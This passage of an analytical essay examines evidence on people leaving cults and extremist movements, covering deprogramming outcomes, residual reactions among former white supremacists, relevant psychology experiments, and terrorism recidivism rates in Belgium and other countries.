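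Exit counselors discussed much of the same material as deprogrammers, but the member agreed to the talks and could end them at any time. In practice the difference was sometimes less clear. Some abducted members soon began to cooperate, or were even relieved, and some exit counselors held supposedly voluntary talks in remote cabins that would have been hard to leave.

The practice changed during the 1980s, partly because deprogrammers had become better at persuading people who were free to go and feared lawsuits. For a time, some American parents had obtained conservatorships, court orders that gave them legal custody of an adult child. The law professor Richard Delgado wanted courts to be able to confine a convert for 30 days of deprogramming after a hearing that the convert did not attend. He argued that freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, which a brainwashed person lacks.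 Anthony objected in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* that Delgado relied on a small minority of scholars to decide which religions brainwashed people, and reported that most courts were no longer receptive to such arguments. He proposed voluntary counseling about the new religions and people's reasons for joining them.

In 1987 a criminal court convicted a member of FAIR's committee of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist whom he had tried to deprogram. By the end of the decade abductions had become rare in the United States, though they continued in Japan.

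### How many went back

The most detailed figures on deprogramming come from parents. In 1982 the psychologist Michael Langone printed a questionnaire in a newspaper that about 1,500 parents of cult members received. The newspaper's publisher, the American Family Foundation, was critical of cults and employed Langone as its research director. Ninety-four parents replied, and 62 of their children had been through a forced deprogramming, which took 8.5 days on average. Twenty-three of the 62 (37%) went back to their group, where 17 stayed and six later left of their own accord.

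Other tallies are similar. By an informal count in Montreal, 8 of 23 people (35%) returned after deprogramming. Steve Dubrow-Eichel and his colleagues reported success in 10 of 15 cases, though they combined deprogrammings with exit counseling. Deprogrammers themselves claimed success rates of 75% to 85%. These samples are small, and even if Langone's 62 families had been typical, the true rate of return could be from about 25% to 50%.

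Psychiatric interviews and tests add little evidence about how often deprogramming succeeded. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Ungerleider and Wellisch compared 50 people in four groups: members who feared deprogramming, members who had returned after it, former members who had left after it, and former members who had left without it. The groups differed in how long people had belonged and how much they had resisted deprogramming, among other things. All 50 had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, so the group sizes can't be used to estimate how often it worked. The members also had a reason to seem healthy, because the researchers had offered to give their test results to a court if necessary.

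Deprogramming almost certainly got some people out sooner. Very few members would have left unaided in any given eight or nine days, and about 63% of those in Langone's survey left and stayed out. The survey can't show how many of those who left would have done so anyway a little later.

Barker's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. If deprogrammers abducted 100 members who had just joined and 63 stayed out, the abductions would account for about 13 extra departures, because about 50 of the 100 would have left within a year without help. If the 100 had already been members for a year, only about 20 would have left during the next year, so the abductions would account for about 43. The former members in Langone's survey had belonged for 28 months on average, which makes the larger number more plausible, but neither is a real estimate. Barker's figures come from one church in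 one city, Langone's families were dealing with several groups, and parents don't choose the moment of an abduction at random. Langone also suggests that some deprogrammers may have seized people who were about to leave anyway.

Abductions could also keep people in the movement. Barker writes that abducted members often returned more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents. One parent told Langone that the group had treated her son as a hero for resisting. If some of the 17 who went back and stayed would otherwise have drifted away, deprogramming lengthened their membership. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar members whose families had planned an abduction but not carried it out, perhaps because a court stopped them, and nobody seems to have done this.

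Coercion failed completely with Toru Goto, a member in Japan. His family confined him in a series of apartments for more than twelve years, from 1995 to 2008, while deprogrammers came to argue with him. He still believed when they let him go, and he returned to the church. Japanese courts later ordered relatives and a deprogrammer to pay him damages. Families usually release people who give in, so anyone they hold for twelve years will be someone who hasn't, and his case therefore doesn't show that longer confinement works less well than shorter confinement. But like most of the Westerners in Chinese prisons, he kept his convictions although other people controlled almost everything around him.

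Even a perfect record of who went back to the church would measure only membership, not values. A person can stay out because he fears another kidnapping, or return because all his friends are there.

### Distress and hostility after leaving

*Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reports that research had repeatedly found that people who left after deprogramming usually had worse things to say about their former group than people who left on their own. The sociologist Trudy Solomon argued that former members learned their hostility from the anti-cult movement, whose members they relied on to interpret their past. Langone and his colleagues replied that people who still liked their group would have avoided that movement, and that its members might have helped others recognize real mistreatment.

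Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God without deprogramming. When he asked how they felt about their time in the group, 67% chose "wiser for the experience". Only 9% said they felt duped or brainwashed, and 7% felt angry. Many still felt some affection for the group, especially for the friends they had made there.

*Leaving Cults* (1991), a critical review of Wright's book of the same name, points out that he found these people through campus advertisements and personal contacts, and did not report how long they had been out. It also says that they didn't speak of brainwashing because they had had no exit counseling and little contact with anti-cult organizations. This objection partly concedes Solomon's point. If former members rarely describe themselves as brainwashed until someone suggests the idea, their use of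 the word is weak evidence about what happened in the group. They could still have been brainwashed, since people can need help to understand what someone did to them.

The evidence on distress is more contradictory. In 1981, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed more than 400 former members of 48 groups, about 70% of whom had been deprogrammed. About half reported "floating", in which a person slips back into a trance-like state familiar from the group, and 40% had nightmares. The deprogrammed former members said they needed 14 months to recover, compared with 24 for the others, and reported less than half as many long-term effects.

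James Lewis and David Bromley asked 154 former members about the same symptoms and found the opposite. Among those who left without counseling, 27% had at least one symptom, compared with 76% of those who had voluntary exit counseling and 89% of those who were deprogrammed.

The two surveys may have reached different kinds of unaided leavers. The first survey probably found many of its respondents through the anti-cult network, since so many of them had been deprogrammed. People who leave unaided and are doing well have little reason to contact such a network, so the unaided leavers in that survey may have been unusually distressed. In Lewis and Bromley's sample, by contrast, more than half had left unaided.

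Their results don't show that deprogramming caused the symptoms, either. The rate was nearly as high after voluntary counseling, so kidnapping can't be the whole explanation. Counselors may have taught people to see ordinary unhappiness as a symptom, or unhappy people may have been more likely to seek counseling. Families may also have intervened mainly when a member was deeply involved or already doing badly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people about their symptoms before anyone counseled them.

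Beckford's interviews suggest that deprogrammers did not invent the distress. Most of the former Unificationists he spoke to had left without deprogramming, but they described shame, guilt, listlessness and frightening psychic experiences, often for six months or more. Most people seem to recover. In Wright's sample, 40% had some difficulty in the first year, but 89% had settled back into ordinary life within two years. Galanter studied 66 people who had left the Unification Church an average of nearly four years earlier. Their general well-being was about the same as that of people who had never belonged, though 36% said that serious emotional problems had emerged after they left.

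A hostile account of the group might help at first. Barker suggests that words such as "cult" and "mind control" can relieve bewildered former members of guilt about what they did, but thinks it is probably healthier to rely on them less over time. If so, deprogramming could have left people both more hostile to the group and quicker to recover, even if the explanation it gave them was too simple.

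### Whether an earlier self comes back

Many deprogrammers and exit counselors believed that the group had imposed a new personality on members without erasing their real one, and that the real one would return once the group lost its influence over them. Deprogrammers who reminded members of their families and earlier lives were trying to bring that personality back.

The speed of some departures fits this idea, since nobody could build a new set of values in eight or nine days. But it would fit equally well if members' values hadn't changed much in the first place. Barker found that the church's religious teaching was an important attraction for many of them, who wanted a better world and found a plan for one in the church.

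Mallett (2000), in *A qualitative study of the experiences of former Bible-based cult members*, reached a similar view of other groups after interviewing five men and five women who had been long-term members. They had mostly joined because they were idealistic or searching for something, already had religious convictions, and met an active recruiter. They could therefore have brought their values into the group and kept them when they left. However, Mallett also describes a "switch" from individual to group identity, and says that members behaved as they did largely because they believed God was always watching. Someone who stops believing that may behave very differently within days but still care about much the same things. After leaving, the ten seemed to grieve as if bereaved, which suggests that they had lost something they valued.

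People could also leave without first rejecting the teaching. Beckford's informants were mostly fed up with exhaustion, poor food, constant fundraising and harsh leaders. Many had long had doubts, but they usually decided to leave on impulse, after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. Some may have kept many of the church's values after leaving.

Floating, a recurring trance in former members, can begin when a sight or sound reminds them of the group. Such a trigger is the first of the signs of suppression described earlier, but here the group's influence returns, so leaving had not overwritten everything the group taught. The trance is still weak evidence about values, because someone who used to chant for hours a day might drift into the rhythm again without wanting anything the group wanted.

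Even a complete return to an earlier self would be hard to recognize. Conway and Siegelman's respondents had joined at 21 on average and belonged for nearly three years. People's values are still developing at that age, so the respondents would probably have changed by 24 even if they had never joined. Their memories could not establish whether they had returned to their earlier selves because, as Barker notes, people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time.

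Galanter came closest to a before-and-after study, because he tested people at the workshops where they were deciding whether to join. But he measured their well-being, social ties and acceptance of the church's creed. If he had also given them a values questionnaire and repeated it after some had joined and left, he could have directly tested the theory of a hidden earlier self.

### People raised in the movement

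The theory can't apply in the same way to people who grew up in such a group, because they have no earlier adult values to recover. Adult converts who leave may be able to return to old friends, a college course or their parents' religion, but people raised in the group may have to learn for the first time how to live outside it, as Megan Phelps-Roper had to learn another way to bring up a child.

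Members of the Unification Church believed that children born to couples whose marriages Moon had blessed would be free of original sin. Yet Barker found that about 90% of the first cohort of these children left the movement. About 60% of adult converts had left after two years, but the children had much longer in which to leave, so we can't tell from these figures whether people raised in the church were more or less likely to stay than converts over the same period.

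The children's upbringing also varied. In the 1970s Moon expected mothers to leave their children with minders and go out to raise funds or work as missionaries, and some children later told their parents how much they resented it. Most went to ordinary schools among people with other values, and they often kept their religion secret there. Some of those who left may have been acting on values they had learned at school. The movement put more effort into the next cohort, with summer camps, a high-school association and a year or two of missionary work after graduation.

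Some people who grew up in the movement have neither clearly stayed nor clearly left. Barker describes adults who accept little or none of the teaching but enjoy the company of the friends they grew up with, and may still want the church to bless their marriage to another member. They could be counted as either members or former members.

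## Former American white supremacists: unwanted thoughts and relapse

Some people who leave the American white supremacist movement describe something like the floating of former cult members. A song or an insult brings back thoughts and feelings that they have rejected. Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017), in *Addicted to Hate*, studied this by interviewing 89 former members of Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi, racist skinhead and Christian Identity groups. (Christian Identity teaches that Jews are literal descendants of the devil.)

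Formers, as they call themselves, are hard to find because most hide their past from employers, neighbors and old comrades. The researchers started with contacts from earlier fieldwork, formers who had spoken in public, and referrals from partner organizations, then asked each person to suggest others. The 68 men and 21 women they interviewed had spent between 3 and 21 years in the movement. Sixty-nine reported committing violent offenses, and 39 had been to prison. All 89 told their life stories in interviews lasting from four to more than eight hours.

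Of the 89 former members, 74 had found it substantially difficult to leave, and 15 said it was not that hard. Sixty-two described either an urge to return to hate or some kind of relapse, and 35 called hate an addiction. Simi and colleagues don't say how many of the 62 only felt an urge and how many gave in to one. They interviewed only people who were out of the movement at the time, which excluded anyone who had relapsed for good, so the study covers only temporary relapses.

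Longer relapses do happen. Jensen and Simi (2021), in *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Disengagement and Deradicalization*, used court records, news reports and biographies to trace 300 American extremists who had stopped offending, left a group or given up their beliefs. The largest category was 120 people who had left a group and stopped offending but whose current beliefs were unclear from the sources. Many of them had gone back to extremism or committed ordinary crimes for a time while they were leaving. Jensen and Simi don't report what proportion returned to extremism.

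### Flashes and outbursts

Simi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of residue. The first is a brief, involuntary reaction to a reminder. Teddy (all names are pseudonyms) used to belong to the Hammerskins, a racist skinhead group. When he watches Second World War films, the swastikas in the background give him goose bumps, even when the Germans are losing. The feeling passes, and he doesn't act on it.

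The second kind is a short but complete return to the old behavior, usually under provocation. Bonnie, who had left recently, went back to a fast-food restaurant that had gotten her son's order wrong. An employee, who Bonnie says was Mexican, accused her of trying to get free food. Bonnie shouted an ethnic slur, told the woman to get out of the country, said "White power" and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was deeply ashamed when she told the researchers about it.

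Bonnie's slur is weak evidence that the movement had a lasting effect on her, because people who never joined a white supremacist group also shout racist abuse when they lose their temper. The salute is better evidence, since someone who had never been a member would be unlikely to give one. But she may have given it because it was the most hurtful gesture she knew, without sharing the movement's goals again.

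Jackson's case looks more like a surviving value, because he applied the movement's doctrine of racial purity to his own daughter when he had nothing to gain by it. He had left the movement more than 15 years earlier and had since built a new identity around civil rights activism. When he heard that his daughter was seeing a partly Hispanic man, he told her she couldn't because "there is a bloodline", and he made her cry. It took him about half an hour to realize what he had done.

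Simi and colleagues explain such episodes by distinguishing fast, emotional thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Years in a closed group that taught its members to divide everyone into friends and enemies had made the hostile reaction automatic. Jackson's deliberate thinking took over within the hour, perhaps because he had been out a long time and had a new identity to return to. The researchers saw little sign of this in Bonnie.

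Not all former white supremacists have changed their minds. Simi and colleagues say that everyone in their sample had stopped identifying with white power. In *How Racial Violence Is Provoked and Channeled*, Blee, DeMichele and colleagues (2017) used 47 interviews from the same project and quote some of the same people. But they say their interviewees had left their groups without necessarily giving up their racist beliefs. A few would have liked to rejoin. Some thoughts that seem to be left over from a former belief may therefore reflect one the person still holds, just as some people who no longer call themselves religious still believe in God. Other former white supremacists clearly reject the racist thoughts that come into their heads. One told Blee and colleagues, "I don't believe that stuff but it pops up as a reflex."

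### Talking themselves out of it

Many formers have worked out things to say to themselves when the old reaction comes. Darren drives a truck in New Mexico, where he says most of the other truck drivers are Mexican. If one cuts him off, he starts to think that the man is in the country illegally and has no license. Then he tells himself that the man may just be having a bad day, and that "you're not that guy anymore". Teddy drops to his knees and prays. He says he has exchanged one idol for another, and Simi and colleagues agree that his new faith seems to give him the same kind of quick, strong feeling with different content. (Some militants make a more drastic exchange and join an opposing extreme.)

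Simi and colleagues report mixed results from self-talk. Darren says the tendency is always there, so in his case self-talk only suppresses it. Carter, who once lived in a paramilitary compound, says he eventually got rid of it all, but he needed nine years to unlearn the hatred he had learned in less than two. For years he didn't pick up a Bible, because he could read it only in the racist way the compound had taught him.

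If Carter is right, the old disposition can disappear with enough time. But our only evidence is his own account, and he may not yet have encountered a reminder that would bring it back.

### Extinction

Psychologists have studied two processes in the laboratory that could produce reactions like these. One is extinction, in which an animal or a person learns that a signal no longer predicts what it used to. For example, a rat learns to fear a tone that is always followed by a shock. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing in fear.

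The American psychologist Mark Bouton argues that the rat keeps the first lesson but learns a second one, that the tone is now safe, and this new memory inhibits the old one. The second lesson depends more than the first on when and where the rat learned it. The fear can therefore return after some weeks, after an unexpected shock, or when the rat hears the tone outside the place where it learned that the tone was safe.

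By analogy, a former white supremacist who has learned to feel at ease with Black colleagues at work may feel the old hostility again among old friends or at a concert. Melanie, a former member of the American Nazi Party, told Simi and colleagues that a week of white power music would put her back in "that mindset". If she is right, she would relearn in days what takes a newcomer far longer, which would be strong evidence that some of the old mindset had survived. But this is her prediction, and nobody has tested it.

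Later research supports Bouton's account. Extinguished reactions have returned in many experiments on animals and people, although the strength of the return varies a good deal between individuals. In a 2019 experiment, Lacagnina and colleagues identified the cells in one part of a mouse's brain that were active when it learned a fear, and the different cells that were active during extinction. When they silenced the cells from the original learning, the fear was less likely to return with time, so the original memory must have survived extinction.

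However, extinction may sometimes change the old memory as well. Khalaf and colleagues (2018) studied mice with a month-old fear of shocks. The fear faded only if the cells that were active when the mice recalled it stayed active during the treatment, which suggests that the treatment revised the original memory and didn't just cover it with a new one. So overwriting and suppression may both occur even with a simple fear in mice, and a political creed is far more complicated.

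A simpler explanation for many of the formers' flashes is that the old responses may never have been extinguished. Extinction requires someone to meet the old signal repeatedly without the old consequences, but most formers cut every tie to their former lives, and people who avoid a reminder have little chance to learn a new response to it. Alicia, formerly of the World Church of the Creator, had not listened to white power bands for many years, yet snippets of the songs still came into her head. Megan Phelps-Roper, by contrast, deliberately spent time with the people she used to picket, and she says that her hostile thoughts about them faded.

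### Thought suppression

The other process is the rebound of thoughts that people try to suppress. In a 1987 experiment, the American psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think about a white bear for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they did. The students rang it repeatedly. When they were then told to think about the bear, they thought about it more than students who had been free to do so from the start. Wegner later proposed that people who suppress a thought have to keep checking whether it has come back, and that this checking makes the thought come to mind easily, especially when they are tired or distracted.

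A 2020 meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis found that suppressed thoughts tended to return more strongly afterwards, but this rebound is not inevitable. In 2023, Mamat and Anderson trained 120 people in 16 countries to block out either specific fears or neutral events whenever a reminder appeared. After three days, the suppressed fears had become less vivid and less distressing, with no sign of a rebound. The results may differ because Wegner's students had to keep an idea out of their minds for minutes on end, whereas Mamat and Anderson's participants practiced stopping a particular thought each time something prompted it.

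Formers seem to handle unwanted thoughts in several ways. The one who spoke of a reflex said that he or she would "smash it down", which may make such thoughts more or less frequent, depending on which experiment it resembles. Darren lets himself notice the thought, then thinks of a kinder explanation for the other driver's behavior. This is closer to reconsidering the thought than to suppressing it, so a rebound seems less likely.

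Simi and colleagues recorded occasions when former white supremacists noticed a reaction returning, but they did not test for extinction or rebound. To test for extinction, researchers would have to compare a person's reactions to the same reminder in old and new surroundings. To test for rebound, they would have to ask some former white supremacists to suppress their racist thoughts and others to let them pass, then count how many each group had.

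### Is hate an addiction?

Simi and colleagues define addiction as chronic, compulsive and unwanted thoughts, feelings and behavior that continue despite bad consequences and leave people feeling they have lost control. They say they cannot settle whether hate is a form of addiction, and they don't propose it as a new diagnosis. They also acknowledge that the former white supremacists may have forgotten or reshaped much of what happened, that their sample is not representative because it was built on referrals, and that people sometimes describe their bad behavior in medical terms because this relieves them of responsibility.

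The study's most serious weakness is probably that it had no comparison group. People who have left the army, a strict church or a gang of football hooligans may also get goose bumps from old songs and slip back into old habits when provoked. If they do so as often as these former white supremacists, the reactions are not specific to hatred. Simi and colleagues point out that activities other than drug-taking also stimulate the brain's reward system, but this is true of so many pleasures that it doesn't help distinguish an addiction to hate from ordinary enjoyment.

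Formers who volunteer for interviews may also have had an unusually hard time. Gould (2021), in *Hate Exhaustion, Emotional Support, and Desistance From White Supremacist Groups*, recruited a separate sample of 12 in much the same way, through media coverage, referrals and programs that help people leave, and 11 of them did anti-racist work. The New Republic's *Can a White Supremacist Learn Not to Hate?* describes a former Klan member who regularly tells her story to college classes. People who do this have thought hard about their past and have often explained it. Those who lost interest when they were young and never mentioned the movement again are much less likely to be in either sample.

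Some of the 35 who spoke of addiction may also have picked up the idea from Life After Hate, an organization of former white supremacists that helps others leave. It advised Simi and colleagues and helped them find people to interview. PBS's *Recovering from Hate* profiles one of its co-founders, Christian Picciolini, who says, "I've spent the last 20 years leaving and it never really gets easier." Others may have picked up the idea in drug treatment. According to New Scientist's *On the Origins of White Nationalism* (2018), two thirds of the 103 former white supremacists whom Simi studied had had problems with drugs or alcohol. But people who have been addicted to a drug should be good judges of whether leaving the movement felt similar.

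Simi and colleagues reply that the distinction between real and metaphorical addiction is misleading, since clinicians also diagnose addiction partly by asking people about their urges. That is true, but clinicians can also check how much someone drinks or whether they shake when they stop, and nobody has made comparable observations of former white supremacists.

It is also unclear what formers would be addicted to. In a 2025 article based on the 47 interviews, Latif and colleagues examined what violence and sex meant to members while they were still active. *The Body in Extremist White Supremacy*, the researchers' summary in Sociology Lens, says violence gave people a high they craved and quotes a fighter who called it "intoxicating". The 2025 article doesn't measure what happened to the craving after they left. Gould cites earlier work by Latif and colleagues on the nostalgic attachment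 some formers feel to their old group, which can draw them back in. Formers who miss the violence or the group may no longer hold its beliefs.

The 12 former white supremacists in Gould's study had joined at 18 on average and left at 30. She argues that they left because of "hate exhaustion", a kind of burnout from keeping up the hatred the group expected. This suggests that some of them found it hard to give up the excitement and the company rather than the hatred, though it doesn't rule out addiction, since addicts also get tired of their drug. Simi and colleagues insist that what stayed with people went beyond missing their comrades, and Jackson's outburst at his daughter supports this.

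They may overstate how permanent the residue is. In their article, they write that transformation is "never complete nor total", but in *White supremacy can be addictive* (2017), a summary for general readers, they call it "rarely complete". The milder claim fits their data better, because 27 of the 89 apparently described neither an urge to return nor a relapse.

### Five brain scans

Simi and a group of neuroscientists seem to have made the only attempt to measure bias in formers directly, in a small pilot study (Molfese, Nielson and colleagues, 2018). While participants looked at neutral images and racially or politically charged ones, the researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs, and EEG, which shows when. New Scientist reports that they compared five formers with five mixed martial arts fighters, who had probably suffered similar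 brain injuries. Images such as an interracial couple activated emotional regions in the formers' brains but not in the fighters'. The researchers concluded that the formers' racial bias occurs before more deliberate thinking.

This would fit what Jackson and Darren say about themselves, but the evidence is very weak. With five people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about two standard deviations, which is very large. Activity in a brain region involved in emotion also doesn't tell us which emotion the person felt. A former white supremacist who has spent years regretting that he attacked interracial couples might react strongly to a picture of such a couple because he feels ashamed. The researchers could have learned more by including active members and people who had never joined but grew up in similar families.

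A timed implicit test would be cheaper, and researchers could give it to enough formers to average out the noise in individual scores. They would also need to test people who had never joined, since many of them show some racial bias on such tests.

### Residue of beliefs learned late

Former believers who still value tradition and obedience mostly absorbed those values as children, whereas white supremacists mostly learned their ideology later. DeMichele, Simi and Blee (2021), in *Research and Evaluation on Domestic Radicalization to Violent Extremism*, report that 67% of the 47 former white supremacists came from families with no involvement in extremism. They write that people usually learned to hate after joining. One woman told Blee and colleagues that nobody gave her any racist literature or instruction during her first year and a half around a racist group. Speckhard and AbiNajm, in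 a different sample, also found that many people adopted the ideology over time, having generally joined for belonging and a sense of purpose.

Many had nevertheless grown up with more ordinary racism. In the same 47 interviews, 69% said their families had taught them ideas the movement shares. One woman's grandfather used to shout at Black and Arab soccer players and warned her never to bring home friends like them. Windisch's dissertation, *From Swaddling to Swastikas* (2019), found racist upbringing across a sample of 91 former white supremacists, though few had close relatives in a white supremacist organization.

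Bonnie's slur and Darren's suspicions about Mexican drivers could therefore be older than their membership. But Teddy's thrill at seeing a swastika, the songs in Alicia's head and Carter's way of reading the Bible almost certainly came from the movement. These three learned the ideology in their teens or later, yet their reactions lasted for years after they rejected it. So a disposition can survive a sincere change of mind even if it wasn't the first one the person learned.

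There is less evidence about people who joined as mature adults. Many former white supremacists joined in their teens, when values are still developing, and none of these studies compares them with people who joined well into adulthood.

Recovery is also harder to define for formers who learned racism as children. A former who grew up without it can return to roughly what he believed before he joined, but if one who learned it at home did the same, he would give up the conspiracy theories and the salutes and keep the prejudice.

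## Terrorism convicts in Belgium: how many reoffend

Unlike the interviews with former white supremacists, criminal records can include people who permanently returned to a movement, if a court convicts them again. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) uses Belgium's national register of convictions to follow people after a first conviction for terrorism between 2006 and 2024.

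The register contained 657 such people aged 16 or over. The researchers left out 42 because important dates were missing, and another 208 because courts had convicted them in absentia, which made it hard to know whether they were still alive or in the country. Among the remaining 407, the median age at the time of the terrorism offense was 25, and nearly half had been convicted of an earlier offense. Most cases involved Islamist terrorism.

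Courts convicted ten of the 407 (2.5%) of terrorism a second time. This figure is imprecise because there were so few cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 4.5%. Seventy-six people (18.7%) committed a new offense of any kind. The first new offense was a traffic violation in 40 cases, a violent crime in ten, a public order offense in eight and terrorism in seven. Three more people returned to terrorism after first committing some other offense. The traffic violations were serious enough to reach a court, but they are not evidence of whether the driver still believed in jihad.

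### Why the rates rose

In the first wave of the research, which ended in 2020, the rates were only 1.1% for terrorism and 9.9% for any offense. Part of the rise comes from the extra years of follow-up. Of the 407 people, 286 had also been in the first wave, when 43 of them (15%) had reoffended. By 2024, 73 (26%) had, although courts had meanwhile acquitted two of the original 43. Only three of the 121 newer people had reoffended. The overall rate of 18.7% combines people followed for a long time after conviction with people followed only briefly.

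The rest of the rise comes from leaving out people convicted in absentia, whom the first wave had included. Only five of these 208 people (2.4%) had a new conviction of any kind, presumably because Belgian courts seldom learn what someone is doing in Syria. With them included, the rate for any offense would have been 13% (81 of 615), more than five points lower.

### Following people for different lengths of time

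Someone convicted in 2010 has had far longer to reoffend than someone convicted in 2023. Survival analysis, which takes its name from studies of how long patients live, allows for this. The most common version, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, divides time into short periods and works out what share of the people still under observation got through each one without reoffending. It then multiplies these shares together:

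chance of not reoffending = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of people still under observation at the start of a period, and d is the number who reoffend during it.

Suppose researchers follow ten convicts and one reoffends in the first year, so 90% get through that year without reoffending. Four of the other nine were convicted only a year before the study ended, so the second-year calculation excludes them. If one of the remaining five reoffends in the second year, 80% of that group get through it. The estimated chance of going two years without reoffending is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated chance of reoffending is 28%. Dividing two reoffenders by ten convicts would give only 20%, because it would treat the four recent convicts as if they had completed a second year without an offense.

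For the same reason, Vande Velde and Mine's curve for any offense passes 20% five years after conviction, although only 18.7% of the sample had reoffended by the end of the study. The curve is nearly flat after five years. Of the 76 reoffenders, 25 committed their first new offense within a year of conviction, and only three after more than five years.

The estimate is still probably too low. A new offense counted only once a court had ruled on it, which took 1.6 years on average, and none of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded reoffense yet. The researchers also had to measure time from conviction instead of release, because the register doesn't show when or whether anyone served a sentence. A man three years into a ten-year sentence therefore counts as having gone three years without reoffending. Of those sentenced to between one and three years, 28% reoffended, compared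 with one of the 29 people sentenced to ten years or more.

Prison probably also explains why leaders of terrorist groups had a low reoffending rate. After allowing for age, earlier convictions and other differences, Vande Velde and Mine found that leaders reoffended at about a quarter of the rate of people who had only given material help. But 69% of the leaders had received sentences of more than five years, and the researchers think that many of them had no chance to reoffend. The low rate therefore doesn't show that leaders are especially likely to change their minds.

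The number of earlier convictions was the strongest predictor of a new offense, as it is for ordinary criminals. Ten cases were too few to look for predictors of a return to terrorism.

### What a criminal record leaves out

The register doesn't record people's beliefs, their contacts with old comrades, or offenses that the police failed to detect. It includes foreign convictions only for Belgian nationals, and it can't show that someone has gone back to fighting in a country where no court will try him. Someone who dies carrying out a new attack can't be convicted either, so the survival analysis would stop following him at his death without counting the attack as reoffending.

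A study of reconvictions would miss some of the best-known returns to terrorism in Europe in this way. *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* examines 12 attacks and alleged plots between 2014 and 2020 that involved people with earlier terrorism convictions, including Usman Khan, the London attacker, and Cherif Kouachi. French police arrested Kouachi in 2005 as he prepared to leave for the war in Iraq, and he was convicted in 2008. The authorities watched him more closely after his brother returned from Yemen in 2011, but they found no evidence of new terrorist activity and stopped watching him in July 2014. Six months later the brothers killed 12 people in the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, and police shot both men dead. Because Kouachi could not be tried again, a study of reconvictions would never have recorded his return to terrorism, which came more than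 six years after his conviction.

Adding a few such cases would hardly change a national rate, but they can be the most serious. In a study of jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022, Hacker and Pisoiu (2024) found that attackers with a terrorism record caused more casualties than others and seemed to evade the authorities more often.

### Rates in other countries

Most other official counts are also low. Thomas Renard studied 557 jihadists convicted in Belgium between 1990 and 2019. Hodwitz (2021) reports in *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* that 2.3% of them were convicted of terrorism again. Renard also counted people who had returned to terrorism, or probably had, without a new conviction, which brought the total to 27 (4.8%). His result agrees with Vande Velde and Mine's but doesn't independently confirm it, because many of the same people must be in both studies.

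Hodwitz maintains a database of people convicted of terrorism-related offenses in the United States since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the first study based on it, nine of 561 people (1.6%) had committed a new offense of any kind, five of them while still in prison. By mid-2020, 20 of 629 had done so, including 11 of the 354 people who had been released. Those 11 had mostly committed ordinary offenses, such as forgery, domestic violence, stealing groceries or driving without a license. Only one case had a possible link to terrorism. A man convicted of smuggling people, including members of Hezbollah, went back to smuggling.

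Hodwitz contrasts these figures with ordinary American offenders, 68% of whom were rearrested within three years of release in one government study. That comparison is reasonable for new offenses of any kind, though an arrest requires less proof than a conviction. The Belgian rate to compare with rates for ordinary offenders is 18.7%. Using the 2.5% rate would be misleading because it counts only terrorism, a rare crime, while the rates for ordinary offenders count everything from shoplifting to murder.

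*The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* also analyzes 269 Islamist terrorism convictions and attacks in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2015. Few of the people involved had been convicted of terrorism on two separate occasions, but the rate is "appreciably higher" if it includes those whose earlier offense was related to extremism but wasn't terrorism. This suggests that a fair number of terrorists had already committed an extremism-related offense. Because the calculation starts with terrorists and looks back at their records, it doesn't show how many people with an extremism-related conviction go on to commit terrorism, which could still be very few.

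The same article cites a French study that found a much higher rate. In 2020 the Center for the Analysis of Terrorism in Paris reported that 60% of those who had left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011 committed a new terrorist offense after they came back. These people had gone to war for the cause, whereas the Belgian and American samples include many who gave money or other help. Some had also been back for decades, and several new wars in that time gave them more chances to reoffend. The study may also be missing fighters who came home and never attracted attention, which would make its rate too high.

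The table sets these results beside others that Hodwitz collected.

| People followed | What counted as a return | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, convicted in person 2006–2024 | New terrorism conviction | 2.5% of 407 |
| Belgium, jihadists convicted 1990–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 2.3% of 557 |
| The same 557 | Conviction, or known or suspected return | 4.8% |
| United States, released by 2020 | Any new offense | 3.1% of 354 |
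| United Kingdom, released prisoners, 2013–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 3% of 196 |
| Netherlands, released prisoners, 2012–2018 | Reoffending | Just under 6% of 189 |
| Spain, jihadists, 2004–2018 | Return to terrorism, in prison or after | About 7% |
| Northern Ireland, released in 1998 | Rearrest within 13 years | 5% of 453 |
| Guantánamo, released by 2019 | Confirmed return | 17% of 729 |
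| The same 729 | Confirmed or suspected return | About 30% |
| France, fighters who left 1986–2011 | New terrorist offense after coming back | 60% |

The rates tend to rise as the definition of a return to terrorism gets broader. Intelligence agencies, for example, can suspect a former Guantánamo detainee of rejoining a group on evidence that would not convict him.

### A rate of 65% from memoirs

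Returns to terrorism are hard to measure because terrorists try to avoid detection and some return only after many years. To get around both problems, Altier, Boyle and Horgan (2019), in *Returning to the Fight*, used 87 autobiographical accounts by members of more than 70 groups. The accounts described 185 spells of involvement in terrorism, since some people left and rejoined several times.

In *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, an article for general readers, Altier and Boyle (2019) report on 82 spells of involvement in terrorism that ended in prison. About 65% of the people went back to terrorism after these spells, compared with 58% after spells they had ended voluntarily.

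The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman rejects this in *On Recidivism* (2021). He argues that the sample is unrepresentative and that it makes little sense to speak of a single global population of terrorists. He also argues that Altier and colleagues confuse the percentage of recidivists in a sample with a base rate, the share of all terrorists who return to terrorism.

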